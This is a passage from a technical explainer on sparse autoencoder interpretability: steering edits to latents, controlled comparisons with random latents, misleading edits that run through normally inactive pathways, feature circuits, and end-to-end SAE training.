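In the best-known interventions, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues set individual latents in Claude 3 Sonnet to fixed values while the model was generating text. One latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on images of it. When they fixed this latent at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

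A latent for code errors allowed a more precise test. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid arguments. When the researchers raised its activation to three times its maximum on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to minus five times its maximum on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault. With a small change to the prompt, the model rewrote the code correctly, but this depended on the prompt's exact wording.

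Another latent was active on functions that perform addition, including functions that only call another function that adds. With this latent set to five times its maximum activation, the model's output gave 3 as the result of a function multiplying 1 by 2, and described the function as returning the sum.

These results are good evidence about the directions involved. The researchers described the latents from the text that activated them, then predicted what would happen in contexts where the latents were inactive. If the descriptions were unrelated to the latents' effects, the researchers would have been unlikely to predict such specific changes.

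However, the values were far outside the normal range, and a ReLU encoder never produces negative ones. The examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such predictions succeed. In later benchmarks, described in the previous section, prompts and supervised directions worked better for steering.

### Edits of ordinary size, with random latents for comparison

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, ran a more controlled test on two small Gemma 3 models. They looked for latents that predicted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in eight datasets, discarded those whose activity depended strongly on prompt format or option order, and chose 55 of the rest for testing. They then edited one latent at a time, keeping the reconstruction error, and did the same with random latents that were active on the same kinds of prompt.

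They measured the gap between the logit of the correct answer and that of the strongest wrong answer. Editing the chosen latents on the tokens of the question or the options produced an average absolute change of 0.187 in this gap, compared with 0.146 for random latents. Editing the chosen latents corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random latents. At the final token of the prompt, random latents had the larger effect.

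Rewording the prompt or reordering the options could reverse the direction of the effects, and making an edit stronger increased its effect steadily in only about half of the cases. The random latents were also not matched to the chosen ones for the size of the edit. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for this, the chosen latents had a clear advantage over the random ones only on the tokens of the options.

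They also adapted HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false answers. Its latents moved the gap by 1.76 on average at the final token, more than seven times as much as random latents did, but they did not correct detectably more answers. More than 95% of the HalluSAE latents had failed the check for dependence on format and similar artefacts. A latent can therefore predict errors and strongly affect the output without causing the errors.

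### An edit can use a pathway that is normally inactive

In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit can mislead even when it has exactly the predicted effect. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, this happens when the edited direction combines two parts. One is correlated with the concept but has no effect on the output, and the other affects the output but is normally inactive.

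A small example shows how this works. Suppose a model's activation has three coordinates. For a plural subject it is (1, 1, 0), and for a singular subject it is (0, 0, 0). The model computes

y = h₁ + 2h₃

and writes "are" if y is above 0.5 and "is" otherwise. The model normally uses only the first coordinate. It ignores the second, and the third is always zero.

Now suppose a latent has the direction (0, 0.71, 0.71) and a matching encoder vector. Its value is 0.71 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, so it detects plurals perfectly. Removing it from a plural activation, while keeping the error, subtracts (0, 0.5, 0.5) and leaves (1, 0.5, −0.5). The output becomes 1 − 1 = 0, and the model writes "is".

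The latent detects plurals, and removing it changes the verb to the singular, yet the model never uses this latent's direction to choose the verb. The first coordinate, which the model does use, is still 1 after the edit. The edit changes the verb because it turns the information in the second coordinate into a value on the third, which no natural input does. Restricting the latent to natural values doesn't prevent this, because removing it sets it to zero, its normal value for singular subjects.

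Editing the two parts of the direction separately can reveal the problem. Setting the second coordinate to its singular value does not change the verb, and the third coordinate already has the same value for both kinds of subject. Checking whether edited activations resemble natural ones would also help, because the third coordinate is never −0.5 in natural activations.

A sparse autoencoder trained for reconstruction is unlikely to learn this direction, since the third coordinate never varies and including it only adds error. The risk is greater when researchers choose directions or latents by their effect on the output. RAVEL partly does this, because it trains a mask that selects which latents to transfer. This may be one reason partly random dictionaries can do well on it.

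If editing a latent doesn't change the model's output, that doesn't prove the latent is irrelevant. For example, if a model writes "are" whenever at least one of two copies of the plural signal is present, removing either copy alone has no effect, although the model uses both.

A successful edit shows that changing the activation along a latent's direction, by the amount and in the contexts tested, causes the host model's behaviour to change. This can be enough for someone who only wants to control the model's output. It doesn't show that the unedited model produces the behaviour in the same way, or that the latent is the only or best unit for describing it. To show either, researchers also have to trace what happens between the latent and the output.

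### Circuits made of latents

Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues (2025) trace such connections in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. A circuit is a graph of the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. Here the parts are latents from autoencoders at many sites in the model, and the links show how latents in earlier layers affect those in later ones.

The method first needs a number m that summarises the behaviour, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Editing every latent separately would take too many runs of the model, so the researchers estimate each effect from the gradient:

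effect of latent i ≈ (∂m/∂z_i) (z′_i − z_i).

The gradient gives the rate at which m changes with the latent's value, and a single backward pass computes it for all latents. Here z′_i could be the latent's value on a similar sentence with a singular subject. The researchers keep the latents with the largest estimated effects and estimate the links between them similarly. They then test how much of the behaviour remains when they remove everything outside the circuit.

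The circuit also includes the reconstruction errors as separate nodes. If an error node has a large effect, the behaviour depends on something the dictionary doesn't represent. A circuit made only of latents would omit this dependence.

Estimates from gradients can be wrong when the true effect is not proportional to the size of the edit. In the example with two copies of the plural signal, a small change to either copy has no effect, so both would look unimportant. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat estimated links as candidates that researchers must still test by intervention. These tests can also help expose a normally inactive pathway, because the edit would act through later latents that are inactive on ordinary text.

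### Training on the host model's output

Standard training ignores the host model's output, so Dan Braun and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train sparse autoencoders end to end. During training, the reconstruction replaces the activation, the frozen host model completes its computation, and the loss uses the KL divergence to compare the resulting predictions with the original ones:

L = KL(original predictions, predictions with the reconstruction) + λ Σ |z_i|

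End-to-end sparse autoencoders learn directions that strongly affect the model's output, even if their variance is small, and leave out high-variance directions that have no effect on it. Braun and colleagues found that these autoencoders needed fewer active latents than standard ones to preserve the host model's performance equally well.

But a reconstruction could match the model's output by sending information through later layers in an unusual way, as the edit in the plural example does. Braun and colleagues addressed this with a version that is also trained to reproduce the activations of later layers.

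End-to-end training also removes the independent check that Bricken and colleagues valued in standard training. Because end-to-end training rewards effects on the output, finding such effects afterwards is weaker evidence that a latent is meaningful. Researchers can still test whether a latent's effect fits its description, because the loss doesn't require the effect to match the text that activates the latent.
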